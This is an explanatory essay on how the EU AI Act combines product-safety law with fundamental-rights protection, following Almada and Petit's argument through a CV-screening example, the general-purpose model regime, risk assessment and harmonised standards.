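# Almada and Petit on product safety and fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

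## How fundamental rights entered EU product-safety law, 1985–2021

Marco Almada, of the University of Luxembourg, and Nicolas Petit, of the European University Institute in Florence, are legal scholars who write on technology and EU law. In *The EU AI Act* (2025), they argue that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, combines product safety with the protection of fundamental rights, and that the mixture can go wrong if it overlooks how differently the two traditions work.

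### The New Approach and its successor

Until 1985, European Community directives contained every technical requirement for a type of product. Because the treaty required unanimity, one government could hold up a whole directive over a detail. Since the "New Approach" of 1985, legislators have set only the "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, a division that the Slovenian testing body SIQ describes in *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022).

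Toys came under one of the first laws of the new kind, in 1988, and show how these laws work. The legislator sets the essential requirement that a toy must not endanger the children who play with it. The Commission, the EU's executive, then asks a European standards body to turn that requirement into something a laboratory can measure. Under the resulting harmonised standard, for instance, a toy for under-threes fails if a loose part fits inside a small test cylinder, because a child could choke on a part that small. A manufacturer may make the toy safe in some other way, but one that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat the toy as lawful on the points the standard covers until someone shows otherwise.

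The toy must then pass a conformity assessment before it is sold. If harmonised standards cover all the risks and the manufacturer has applied them, the manufacturer can do the assessment alone. If not, a notified body, which is an independent testing organisation approved by a national authority, has to examine a model of the toy. The manufacturer then signs a declaration, puts the CE marking on the toy and may sell it anywhere in the EU. Public authorities check the toy only after this, if at all, through market surveillance, in which national inspectors test samples and can order a firm to correct, withdraw or recall a product.

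In 2008 the EU turned this practice into a common template, the New Legislative Framework (NLF). It contains standard definitions, standard duties for manufacturers, importers and distributors, and a range of assessment procedures, from self-checking alone to full outside inspection. Later product laws copy these provisions with adjustments.

These laws mostly protected physical interests, above all health and safety. A partial exception is the 2014 directive on radio equipment, which allows the Commission to require that connected devices include safeguards for the user's personal data and privacy. The idea of protecting a fundamental right through a product requirement is therefore older than the AI Act, though in 2014 it concerned two related rights and one class of device.

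### The Charter's test

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, protects rights including dignity, privacy, the protection of personal data and non-discrimination. It applies to the EU's institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. It affects private firms mostly indirectly, through legislation such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the directives on equal treatment at work.

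Public authorities may limit most of these rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter. Any limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also genuinely serve a public interest that the EU recognises or protect the rights of other people.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this test in 2014 to a directive that made telephone and internet companies store records of all their customers' communications. The court found that the directive respected the essence of the right to privacy, because the records left out the content of calls and messages, and that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. But it struck the directive down for failing the necessity requirement, because the directive covered everyone, including people with no link to any crime, and put few limits on who could consult the records.

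Article 47 of the Charter adds the procedural half: anyone who suffers a violation of rights under EU law must have an effective remedy before a tribunal. Set side by side, the two kinds of law look like this:

| | Product safety | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The manufacturer, sometimes with a notified body; inspectors afterwards | A court, or an authority whose decisions a court can review |
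| When? | Before sale, once for a whole product type | Usually after the interference, on the facts of the case |
| By what test? | Does the product meet the requirements, and is the remaining risk acceptable? | Is the interference lawful, necessary and proportionate, and is the essence of the right intact? |
| What can the injured person do? | Report the product; sue for damage under separate liability law | Bring a case and obtain a ruling, and often compensation |

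The contrast is slightly overstated. The GDPR requires some firms to assess risks to people's rights before they process data, which is a preventive duty like those in product-safety law. People injured by a defective product can also claim compensation from the manufacturer. But product liability mainly covers death, injury and property damage, and someone denied a job by a biased program has usually suffered none of these. The contrast in the third row is harder to qualify. A toy that hurts one child in ten million may be acceptably safe, but an employer that has discriminated against one applicant cannot defend itself by showing that it seldom discriminates.

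### Why the Commission chose the product method

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and under Article 51 of the Charter, the Charter creates no new powers. Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows laws against discrimination, but only if every government agrees, and Article 16 covers personal data. Neither could easily support a law on AI in every sector, but Article 114 could, because it allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that the internal market works. It also requires only a qualified majority of governments. The EU based many of its New Approach laws, including the one on toys, on the predecessor of Article 114, which dates from 1987.

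The Act's preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), names Articles 16 and 114 as the legal bases. Its reasoning is mostly about the market. Some member states had begun to explore national rules on trustworthy AI, and divergent rules could fragment the market, so the EU should lay down uniform obligations. Article 16 supports only specific rules on personal data, such as the restrictions on police use of remote biometric identification.

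Article 114 accounts for the AI Act's purpose better than for its method. The Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms, also rests on Article 114 but has no CE marking. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* similarly contrasts the AI Act with the GDPR and the platform laws, because its drafters drew on product-safety rules. The Commission could therefore have chosen a different method for its April 2021 proposal. The product-safety method was practical because standards bodies, notified bodies and inspectors already existed, and much AI was already going into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. It also serves the purpose of Article 114, since a system that passes once can circulate throughout the EU.

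The proposal added a third protected interest: high-risk AI systems would have to be safe for "fundamental rights" in the same way as for health and safety. The essential requirements include documentation, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that they are deliberately open-ended, which leaves the detail to standards, as in any New Approach law. Kaminski (2026), explaining the Act to American lawyers, describes its core as Europe's product-safety regime and notes that the law therefore treats AI systems "as products rather than bureaucratic processes".

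The Act sorts those products by risk. It bans a few practices outright, among them certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems carry most of the duties, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, or a product itself, for which the laws in Annex I already demand an outside check. Or its use may appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas, from biometrics and education to policing and the courts. Some other systems carry only duties of disclosure: a chatbot's users, for example, must learn that they are dealing with a machine. Most AI falls under none of these headings and has no specific product requirements to meet. (Rules for general-purpose models came later in the drafting and follow a different pattern.)

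The 2021 proposal contained almost nothing for the people affected by AI systems. It included no right to complain, no right to an explanation and no requirement for a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Parliament asked for all three in its negotiating position, which it endorsed on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The Act that the legislators signed a year later includes narrower versions.

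### A CV-screening tool under the Act as adopted

Suppose a software firm sells a private retail chain a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. A recruiter uses the ranking to decide whom to reject. One applicant spent three years at home with small children, the tool ranks her lower because of the gap, and the recruiter rejects her. The legislature has postponed the high-risk duties for employment tools, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports, so what follows describes how the Act is meant to work once they apply.

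The tool is high-risk. Point 4(a) of Annex III, as hosted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers recruitment systems, including those meant "to analyse and filter job applications". According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, such systems are high-risk because they may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile people, which includes scoring a person's fitness for a job from personal data.

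The software firm is the provider, the party that develops the system and markets it under its own name, and it has most of the duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes Article 9, which requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate them, and adopt measures against them. The provider must repeat these steps throughout the system's life. "Risk" has its usual engineering meaning, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The firm must also test the tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand, until the "residual risk" "is judged to be acceptable".

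Article 9 does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, so in the first instance the provider has to. The firm might compare how often equally qualified men and women reach the top of the ranking, and decide that a gap of three percentage points is tolerable. Neither Article 9 nor the data-quality rules of Article 10, which require the firm to look for biases and correct them, set a numerical limit. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights", and the childcare example supports that description. Under EU equality law, a neutral criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A penalty for career gaps might stay within the firm's three points and still fail that test. Providers also have less established practice to draw on than toy makers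 do. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the management of risks to fundamental rights as relatively immature compared with that of health and safety.

The provider then assesses its own conformity. For the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the text of *Article 43* on the European Commission's website prescribes a procedure "based on internal control", with no notified body. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of that procedure, *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process matches the documentation. It can then sign the declaration, affix the CE marking, register the tool in an EU database and sell it.

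Self-assessment is common in product law, but the AI Act allows more of it than the rules for toys do. A toymaker must go to a notified body if there is no harmonised standard to follow, and so must the provider of a biometric system under point 1 of Annex III. The provider of a CV-screening tool assesses the tool itself whether or not standards exist. The Commission may change this by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, if self-assessment proves too weak.

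The retail chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. It does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the only step in the Act that examines the effect on rights where the system is actually used. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, that duty falls on public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. If a city council bought the same tool, it would have to describe which groups the tool was likely to affect, the specific harms they faced, and how it would respond if those harms occurred. The Commission's *Recital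 96* page gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of public services, so a private hospital might be covered too.

Two things narrow the gap. The retail chain will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which also concerns people's rights and freedoms. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* also argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public-sector deployers, so national authorities may require more of them, whereas the provider's duties are fully harmonised. On that reading, a government could demand closer scrutiny of how its own agencies use the tool but could not add requirements to the tool itself.

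The applicant may complain to the market surveillance authority if she has grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act. Anyone with such grounds may do so, without showing that the infringement affected them. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page, the authority takes complaints into account "for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities" and handles them under its own procedures. If it has sufficient reason to think that the tool presents a risk, it must evaluate the tool and involve the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. It can then order the firm to correct the tool or take it off the market. This could help later applicants a good deal, but Article 85 does not entitle this applicant to a ruling on her own rejection, compensation or a second interview.

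Her other right, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, is to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the employer of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The employer must have based the decision on the system's output, the decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The GDPR provides one if software rejects an applicant with no human involved, and since a 2023 judgment a score can count as an automated decision when the person deciding relies heavily on it. The new right is therefore likely to have limited practical effect, according to a contribution published by AlgoSoc. It matters most where a recruiter has really weighed the ranking against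 other factors.

She has to seek a remedy outside the Act. In Recital 170, the legislature assumed that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI systems harm. Her remedy would be a discrimination claim in a national court. If she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Those facts are hard for an outsider to get. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that equality law did not entitle a rejected applicant even to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else. An explanation under Article 86 might be enough to start the case if it revealed that the tool had marked her down for the three years at home.

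## The working paper of 2022–2023 and the problem of keeping pace with AI

Almada and Petit first posted their argument on SSRN, an online archive for papers in law and the social sciences, on 30 December 2022, while the legislature was still negotiating the AI Act. They revised it in October 2023, and the European University Institute issued it as a working paper, *The EU AI Act: a medley of product safety and fundamental rights?* Parliament and the national governments reached a political agreement on the Act two months later. The peer-reviewed article came out on 13 February 2025, half a year after the Act entered into force.

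### From "medley" to "hybrid"

Almada and Petit made their bluntest forecast in an early abstract, titled *Between Product Safety and Fundamental Rights*. They thought the AI Act, as a medley meant to combine the best of both bodies of law, might deliver "insufficient levels" of both safety and rights protection. By October 2023 they had made the claim conditional, writing that the medley "can fail" if legislators ignore how differently the two bodies of law are built. This implies that a combination that accounted for those differences could work.

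In the same abstract, Almada and Petit offer "some adjustments to the text and spirit of the AI Act", without listing them or connecting them with the complaint procedure, right to an explanation and impact assessment that Parliament had asked for that June. In *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, Palmiotto (2025) traces the choices during the negotiations that raised or lowered the protection of rights.

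By 2025 the Act was law, and Almada and Petit addressed the people who would implement it and draft later EU legislation. The working paper's "medley" became a "hybrid regulatory framework", and the keywords "ex ante risk specification" and "pacing problem" replaced "harmonized standards" and "legitimacy". Between the two versions, Almada defended a doctoral thesis on 12 July 2024, the day the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal. One chapter of the thesis is based partly on the working paper.

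All the versions since 2023 have the same three themes, in this order: the pacing problem, a mismatch between means and ends (later called the "regulatory lens"), and institutional path dependence.

### Specifying risks in advance

The pacing problem is the difficulty of keeping law up to date with technology that changes faster. The legal scholar Gary Marchant described it in 2011, and Tekla Emborg applied it to the AI Act in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), published ten days after the political deal on the Act. Emborg points out that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. Those figures measure how fast people adopt a product, but it matters more to a regulator whether the product still fits the law's categories.

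Product-safety law is vulnerable to this problem because it requires manufacturers to specify risks before sale. This is manageable for a machine with one use. The maker of a bench saw knows that people will push wood towards a spinning blade with their hands, so an engineer can quickly list the main dangers: cuts from the blade, wood jamming and flying back, and lung damage from dust. A standard can prescribe a guard, and a laboratory can test it. If next year's saws spin faster, the standards body can revise the standard without a change in the law.

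The Act applies the same method to software through the "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. For systems in Annex III, the purpose largely determines whether they are high-risk. The provider can also use it to decide what to test. A firm that sells a CV-screening tool knows that the tool will rank applicants, so it can check whether the tool ranks women or older people lower.

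A large language model has no such purpose. The same model can summarise a contract, tutor a child, write malware or rank CVs, so its developer cannot list the risks of every use in advance. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI and, as Emborg notes, addressed only systems designed for specific purposes. Suppose the firm behind the CV tool had built it on someone else's language model. Under the proposal, the firm would have had to answer for the quality of training data it had never seen, while the model's developer would have had no high-risk duties unless it sold a high-risk system itself.

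### A separate regime for general-purpose models

Legislators had noticed the gap before ChatGPT. The Council, where national governments sit, adopted its position in December 2022, a week after the chatbot's release, but had developed its rules on general-purpose AI through successive drafts over the previous year. It wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses, and to leave the details to a later Commission act. Parliament instead proposed separate duties for "foundation models". Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024), in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, point out that Stanford researchers had introduced that term in August 2021, four months after the Commission published its proposal.

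The final Act also sets separate duties, though it uses the term "general-purpose AI models". Providers of these models must generally write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

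Little of this resembles product law. A general-purpose model gets no CE marking and needs no notified body, and the Commission's AI Office supervises its provider instead of national inspectors. The stricter duties depend on what the model can do, regardless of how it is used, with computing power as a proxy for capability. Kaminski and Andrew Selbst describe these provisions as later additions that depart from the product-safety framework. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes further and calls the new category inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. This supports Almada and Petit's first theme, that the legislature had to work largely outside the product method when AI changed in a way the drafters had not expected.

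The two regimes also fit together poorly. The firm with the CV tool now receives documentation from the model's developer, but nobody has a specific duty to test the model for bias in ranking applicants until someone makes a recruitment product from it. If the retail chain instead has its recruiters paste CVs into an ordinary chatbot, Article 25 may make the chain the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. The chain would then have all of a provider's duties for software whose workings it cannot inspect. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that fast change already strains the Act's assumptions about the supply chain.

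### Could the Act have coped with ChatGPT?

The legislature could add the new regime fairly easily because the Act was still a draft. The Act's means of adapting would have faced a harder test if the 2021 proposal had already been law when ChatGPT arrived.

The quickest of them is Article 7, which lets the Commission add uses to Annex III by delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. Larsson and colleagues describe two conditions. The new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must at least equal that of the uses already in the annex. Parliament had wanted the Commission to be able to change the areas as well, but the final Act does not allow it. Suppose a firm sells a text-only chatbot as a companion for lonely teenagers, and psychologists find that it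 does serious harm. The Commission could not add this use to the annex, because companionship is not one of the eight areas.

Article 7 would not have solved the problem of 2022 either, because it only let the Commission add uses to the annex, and a general-purpose model has no particular use to list.

Standards do more to help the Act keep pace with AI. The Act's requirements are open-ended. A duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, does not go out of date when the technology changes, and standards bodies can revise the details, as they have under the New Approach since 1985. But a standard only gives detail to duties that already apply to a system and cannot bring a new kind of system under the law. The Carnegie Endowment also found in 2024 that general-purpose systems create particular challenges for standard-setting, and the first AI standards have come late.

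The Commission can publish guidelines without waiting for the Parliament or the Council, but these guidelines do not bind the courts. Under Article 112, as adopted in 2024, it must also consider every year whether to amend Annex III or the list of banned practices, and carry out wider evaluations every four years. If the Commission finds that the eight areas in Annex III are too narrow, it has to propose a new law. Passing one need not take as long as the original Act did. The 2026 amendments went from proposal to adoption in about eight months, though they mainly postponed duties.

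The Act would probably have coped with a new kind of recruitment software in 2022, but not with ChatGPT. Defossez and Napier (2026), in *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*, expect the Act's static classification to need continual amendment in reaction to events. *LLMs Meet the AI Act* treats such frequent revision as a threat in itself and recommends ways to avoid amending the law each time the technology changes.

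The later rules on general-purpose models are easier to update, and they need to be, because a numerical threshold can also become outdated. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the Act's threshold, yet the model matched leading American ones on many benchmarks. CERRE warns that computing power may become a poor proxy for risk. But the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and it can designate a model as a systemic risk even if the model is below the threshold. It has no comparable freedom to change the areas in Annex III.

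*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, takes a more favourable view of the Act, presenting it as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators know too little about a new technology's effects to regulate it well, and by the time they know more, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. The paper credits the Act's supervised trials and fundamental rights impact assessment, among other measures. The assessment is the better example because a deployer makes it for an actual use, so it does not depend on what the provider foresaw. But it applies only to systems already classified as high-risk, and most private deployers do not have to make one.

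### Learning while enforcing

In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Dave Lewis and three colleagues in Dublin accept that the Act has a pacing problem and draw a hopeful conclusion from it. They argue that nobody yet knows which technical and legal measures protect rights well, so the Act should at first serve as a framework for finding out. They were not answering Almada and Petit, but their paper is the most developed reply to the pacing objection.

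The Act already provides ways to learn about AI and how to regulate it. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Other provisions cover trials in real conditions, inspections, incident reports and expert panels. Lewis and colleagues classify these activities by the type of AI system, by the interest at stake (health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy or the environment) and by who learns. A person may take a training course, a firm may learn from its own compliance work, and an authority may learn from investigating a firm. They call it "meta-learning" when a body uses the results to revise the rules, and they list 23 such activities, from writing standards to amending the Act itself.

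Suppose inspectors in Dublin, Madrid and Warsaw each find that CV-screening tools built on the same language model mark applicants down for career gaps. If each office keeps the finding in its own files, nobody sees the pattern. Lewis and colleagues want authorities and firms to record such results in open, machine-readable formats and share them as widely as confidentiality allows. A standards body could then add a test for career gaps, and the AI Office could question the model's developer.

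Almada and Petit acknowledge the obstacles. In Ireland alone, ten agencies and departments share market surveillance under the product laws in Annex I, and nine other bodies protect fundamental rights. Regulatory sandboxes exist mainly to help firms manage the risk to their investments. People affected by AI systems have little formal role in these arrangements, though they can complain, ask for an explanation and receive some protection as whistleblowers.

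Their proposal describes how regulators could learn from enforcement, but there is little experience yet to test it on. The legislature has postponed the high-risk rules, and regulators cannot learn from enforcing them until they apply. The Act's advisory forum, through which companies, researchers and civil society are supposed to advise the Commission, held its inaugural meeting only around the middle of 2026, according to Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026). Market surveillance also works best on failures that people notice, such as an injury from a saw. An applicant whom a tool has ranked too low usually does not know what happened. Better information also gives the Commission no new powers, so if inspectors learned that companion chatbots were the real danger, the EU would still need a new law.

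### The price of flexibility

Larsson and colleagues, working from a leaked draft of January 2024, describe how giving the Commission wider powers to keep pace with AI would make the law less predictable, and so harder to plan around. Adding a use to Annex III replaces mostly voluntary good practice with heavy duties, backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. If the Commission does this after a firm has built its product, the firm may find the duties hard or impossible to meet, because it cannot go back and collect or label its training data differently. They think the power to designate individual models is worse still, and at the extreme close to retroactive law.

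Emborg, on Verfassungsblog, doubts that uncertainty will deter investors, and cites the billions of euros that the EU and its members are putting into AI. That is a weak reply, since public spending is little evidence of how private firms react to unpredictable rules. Emborg also suggests preparing an emergency brake on the development of highly capable AI. This would give regulators time to catch up without requiring them to write rules faster, but Emborg concedes that it faces political and industry opposition.

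Delegated acts also face a constitutional limit, since Article 290 TFEU lets them change only the "non-essential elements" of a law. Larsson and colleagues ask whether the definition of high-risk AI can be non-essential in a law about AI. They think the Court of Justice is unlikely to annul the Act over this. Their more practical worry is that decisions about the Act's scope pass from elected politicians to the Commission and the standards bodies. *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence* (Almada, 2024) treats this as the central issue. It argues that a law meant to be technology-neutral delegates the power to decide what the law requires, so scholars should ask who holds that power and what constrains them.

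Delegated power can also reduce protection. The 2026 amendments, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, require the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying which duties may be limited for certain high-risk systems. Emborg answers the democratic worry by pointing out that Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act or revoke the power. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to do either, and it cannot amend the act.

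## The 2025 article: fundamental rights treated as product risks

Almada and Petit argued in 2025 that the Act's combination of product safety and rights protection "can fail if it does not account for the structural differences" between the two traditions. This thesis is conditional. They do not predict that the Act will fail or deny that product law can protect a right. The Act's success would not refute them, because officials might have made it work by taking those differences into account. The thesis is therefore hard to disprove, and it is useful mainly as a guide to where the Act could fail.

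Besides the pacing problem, Almada and Petit point to the regulatory lens and institutional path dependence. They conclude that the Act's design creates practical and theoretical challenges, which they leave to those who implement it and to future EU lawmakers.

*The EU AI Act and the challenge of protecting fundamental rights*, a later article in the same journal, also finds a dual rationale in the Act, but some lawyers doubt that it is much of a hybrid. The post on the Oxford Law Blogs treats the language of rights as rhetoric added to administrative tools that coordinate 27 legal orders, and recommends reading the Act that way. On that view, the Act can disappoint only people who took the language literally. Yet Article 1 makes a high level of protection for fundamental rights one of the Act's purposes, and Article 9 obliges companies to manage risks to those rights, so it seems fair to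 ask whether product safety methods can protect them.

### Harms that a risk estimate can miss

A legal method determines which harms a regulator notices, an effect called a regulatory lens. In product law the lens is risk, which Article 3(2) of the Act defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

The definition suits injuries because hospital records show roughly how often a type of saw injures people, and doctors can agree that a lost hand is worse than a cut finger.

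In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Almada and Anca Radu describe where the definition suits rights less well. Some aspects of a right are hard to measure. An employer that lets software reduce people to a score may offend their dignity, but no test can show how much dignity they have lost. Other harms come from practices that do little damage individually but a lot together.

A hypothetical example illustrates the second problem. Suppose a CV-screening tool cuts the share of applicants over 50 who reach the shortlist from 20% to 18%, while the rate for younger applicants stays at 20%. Each older applicant's chance falls by two percentage points, which nobody could detect from a single rejection. Among 10,000 older applicants, 200 fewer reach the shortlist. If several large employers use the tool, some of those people will miss the shortlist repeatedly.

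The provider has to describe this harm in its risk file. It could write that an applicant's chances fall slightly, and rate the severity as low. It could also write that 200 people a year lose a shortlist place because of their age, and rate the severity as high. Both descriptions are accurate, and Article 9 does not specify which one to use. A simple statistical check might not help either. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb for hiring tests, a group's selection rate is suspicious if it falls below 80% of the most successful group's rate, and here the figure is 90%.

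The product-safety approach also leaves out most AI systems. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, cites the article with Petit for a Commission estimate that the high-risk rules will cover 5% to 15% of AI systems. Article 9 doesn't require anyone to look for small, widespread harms in the rest.

Product law can describe rights differently. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of connected products, also uses the product-safety method, but it refers to risks to compliance with laws that protect fundamental rights, whereas the AI Act refers to risks to the rights themselves. With the Cyber Resilience Act's wording, an inspector can start by asking whether the gap in shortlisting amounts to age discrimination under equality law. If it does, it is unlawful even at two percentage points.

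### Balancing as an answer

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) argues in detail that risk estimates and fundamental rights are compatible. On its account, the Act does not sort systems by risk score alone, because it also involves balancing similar to what courts do in rights cases.

Almada and Petit divide this balancing into two steps. The assessor first weighs a system's potential harm to rights against the purpose it serves, which gives the risk the system would pose without regulation. The assessor then weighs how far a legal measure would reduce that risk against the burden on providers, deployers and regulators. Depending on the result, the law bans the system, attaches requirements to it or leaves it alone. For example, the Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion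 may be equally great in both cases, so only the purpose can explain the difference.

Gasiola and colleagues also examine what it means to "combine" probability and severity. The usual method is to multiply them and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a harmful event, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity. This formula can understate the importance of rare disasters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one harm has a severity of 1,000 and a probability of one in 100,000, while another has a severity of 1 and a probability of 2%. The first scores 0.01 and the second 0.02, so the trivial harm appears twice as important as the grave one.

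They therefore favour a "severity-first" approach, in which assessors establish how serious a harm would be before they consider how probable it is. They find this approach implicit in the Act. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how often the technology causes harm. Annex III likewise lists uses that could affect people severely, and Article 6(3) then lets a provider show that its own system poses no significant risk.

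The Commission admitted in its 2021 impact assessment that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking the effects by severity instead. Judges already have to consider how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate, and a scale could draw on many such decisions. Courts also sometimes put a monetary value on the harm. The EU's General Court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU.

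This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can grade interferences with rights, but a weaker one to the problem of small harms that add up. A severity-first assessor looking at one applicant at a time might dismiss the loss of two percentage points as minor and never multiply it by 10,000. Gasiola and colleagues recognise that the choice of event matters. In the example, any one older applicant has a 2% chance of losing a place because of the tool. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 such applicants loses a place is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would reveal the larger harm.

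Somebody has to impose that requirement, though. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Commission has set out no specific method for calculating risk in either its impact assessment or its 2025 guidelines on banned practices. They warn that letting providers and deployers choose the method allows "risk hacking". A provider could collect very little data on what happens to applicants, observe no harm, put the probability of harm at zero and conclude that there is no risk. It might then do very little under Article 9 or, if its system does not profile people, use Article 6(3) to escape the high-risk rules.

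The framework therefore answers perhaps half of the objection. It explains how a neutral assessor could reconcile risk with rights, and it describes the legislature's choices quite well. But the provider is selling the tool, so it has a stake in the result that a judge balancing an employer's interests against an applicant's does not. The Commission could reduce this problem by prescribing the assessment method, including a count of everyone affected.

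### Who turns rights into technical requirements

Providers also have to translate the law into software. Almada and Radu note that this may be feasible for rules that need little interpretation. For instance, a duty to keep logs for six months is easy to program. The rule against indirect discrimination is much harder to program, because whether a practice is lawful depends on each employer's reasons for it. If the provider gets the law wrong, its mistake can affect every customer, and large systems are slow to change.

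Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung reach a harsher conclusion in *The European Union's AI Act*. They warn that the Act "may deliver far less than it promises" for fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, because it leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to providers, without adequate oversight.

In practice, many providers will prefer to follow a harmonised standard, since this gives them a presumption of conformity. That moves much of the interpretation to CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations whose joint committee is writing the European AI standards. According to Almada, the article with Petit is among the works that argue that the Act effectively delegates a substantial part of regulatory power to such bodies. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, expect the standards to become the law in practice, and call it "downright bizarre" to let private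 bodies decide questions of fundamental rights. (Almada and Petit gave them detailed feedback, so this is not an entirely independent opinion.)

Treating fundamental rights as product risks has little precedent. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, found in 2024 that nobody had used harmonised standards and the CE marking to attest compliance with fundamental rights. The closest precedent, the privacy requirements for connected radio devices, began to apply only in 2025.

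However, Kaminski and Selbst also point out that European standards bodies work under more public control than American ones. The Commission requests the standards, and the Act calls for balanced representation of interests among the people who write them. In 2024, in a case mostly about toy standards, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. If a standard does not deal properly with fundamental rights, the Commission can reject it and write "common specifications" instead.

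How much this helps depends on the Commission, which is not a human rights body. Kaminski and Selbst note that the Court of Justice twice, in 2015 and 2020, struck down arrangements that the Commission had approved for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. They think the Commission has less incentive than the court to reject a weak standard. The Commission may also come under commercial and diplomatic pressure, because European standards bodies must take account of international standards, which American and Chinese organisations are trying to shape.

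Another response is to change who takes part. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper on civil society's role in standard-setting, Galvagna (2023) finds that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. In the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), researchers at Ireland's ADAPT Centre focus on expertise. They say that experience of testing for conformity with fundamental rights is extremely rare, and call for guidance, specialists whom authorities can deploy, and channels for the people affected.

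Equality lawyers and groups representing older workers would improve a standard on recruitment tools. They could insist that providers compare shortlisting rates by age and count the places lost. But they could not give a private committee the authority to decide that a gap of two percentage points is acceptable. It would make more sense for standards to prescribe how to measure the gap, and for legislators and courts to decide how large a gap is tolerable. The Commission could set that limit when it requests or reviews a standard. Providers would lose some certainty, since a tool could meet the standard and still break equality law, but a tool can already meet the Act's requirements and break equality law.

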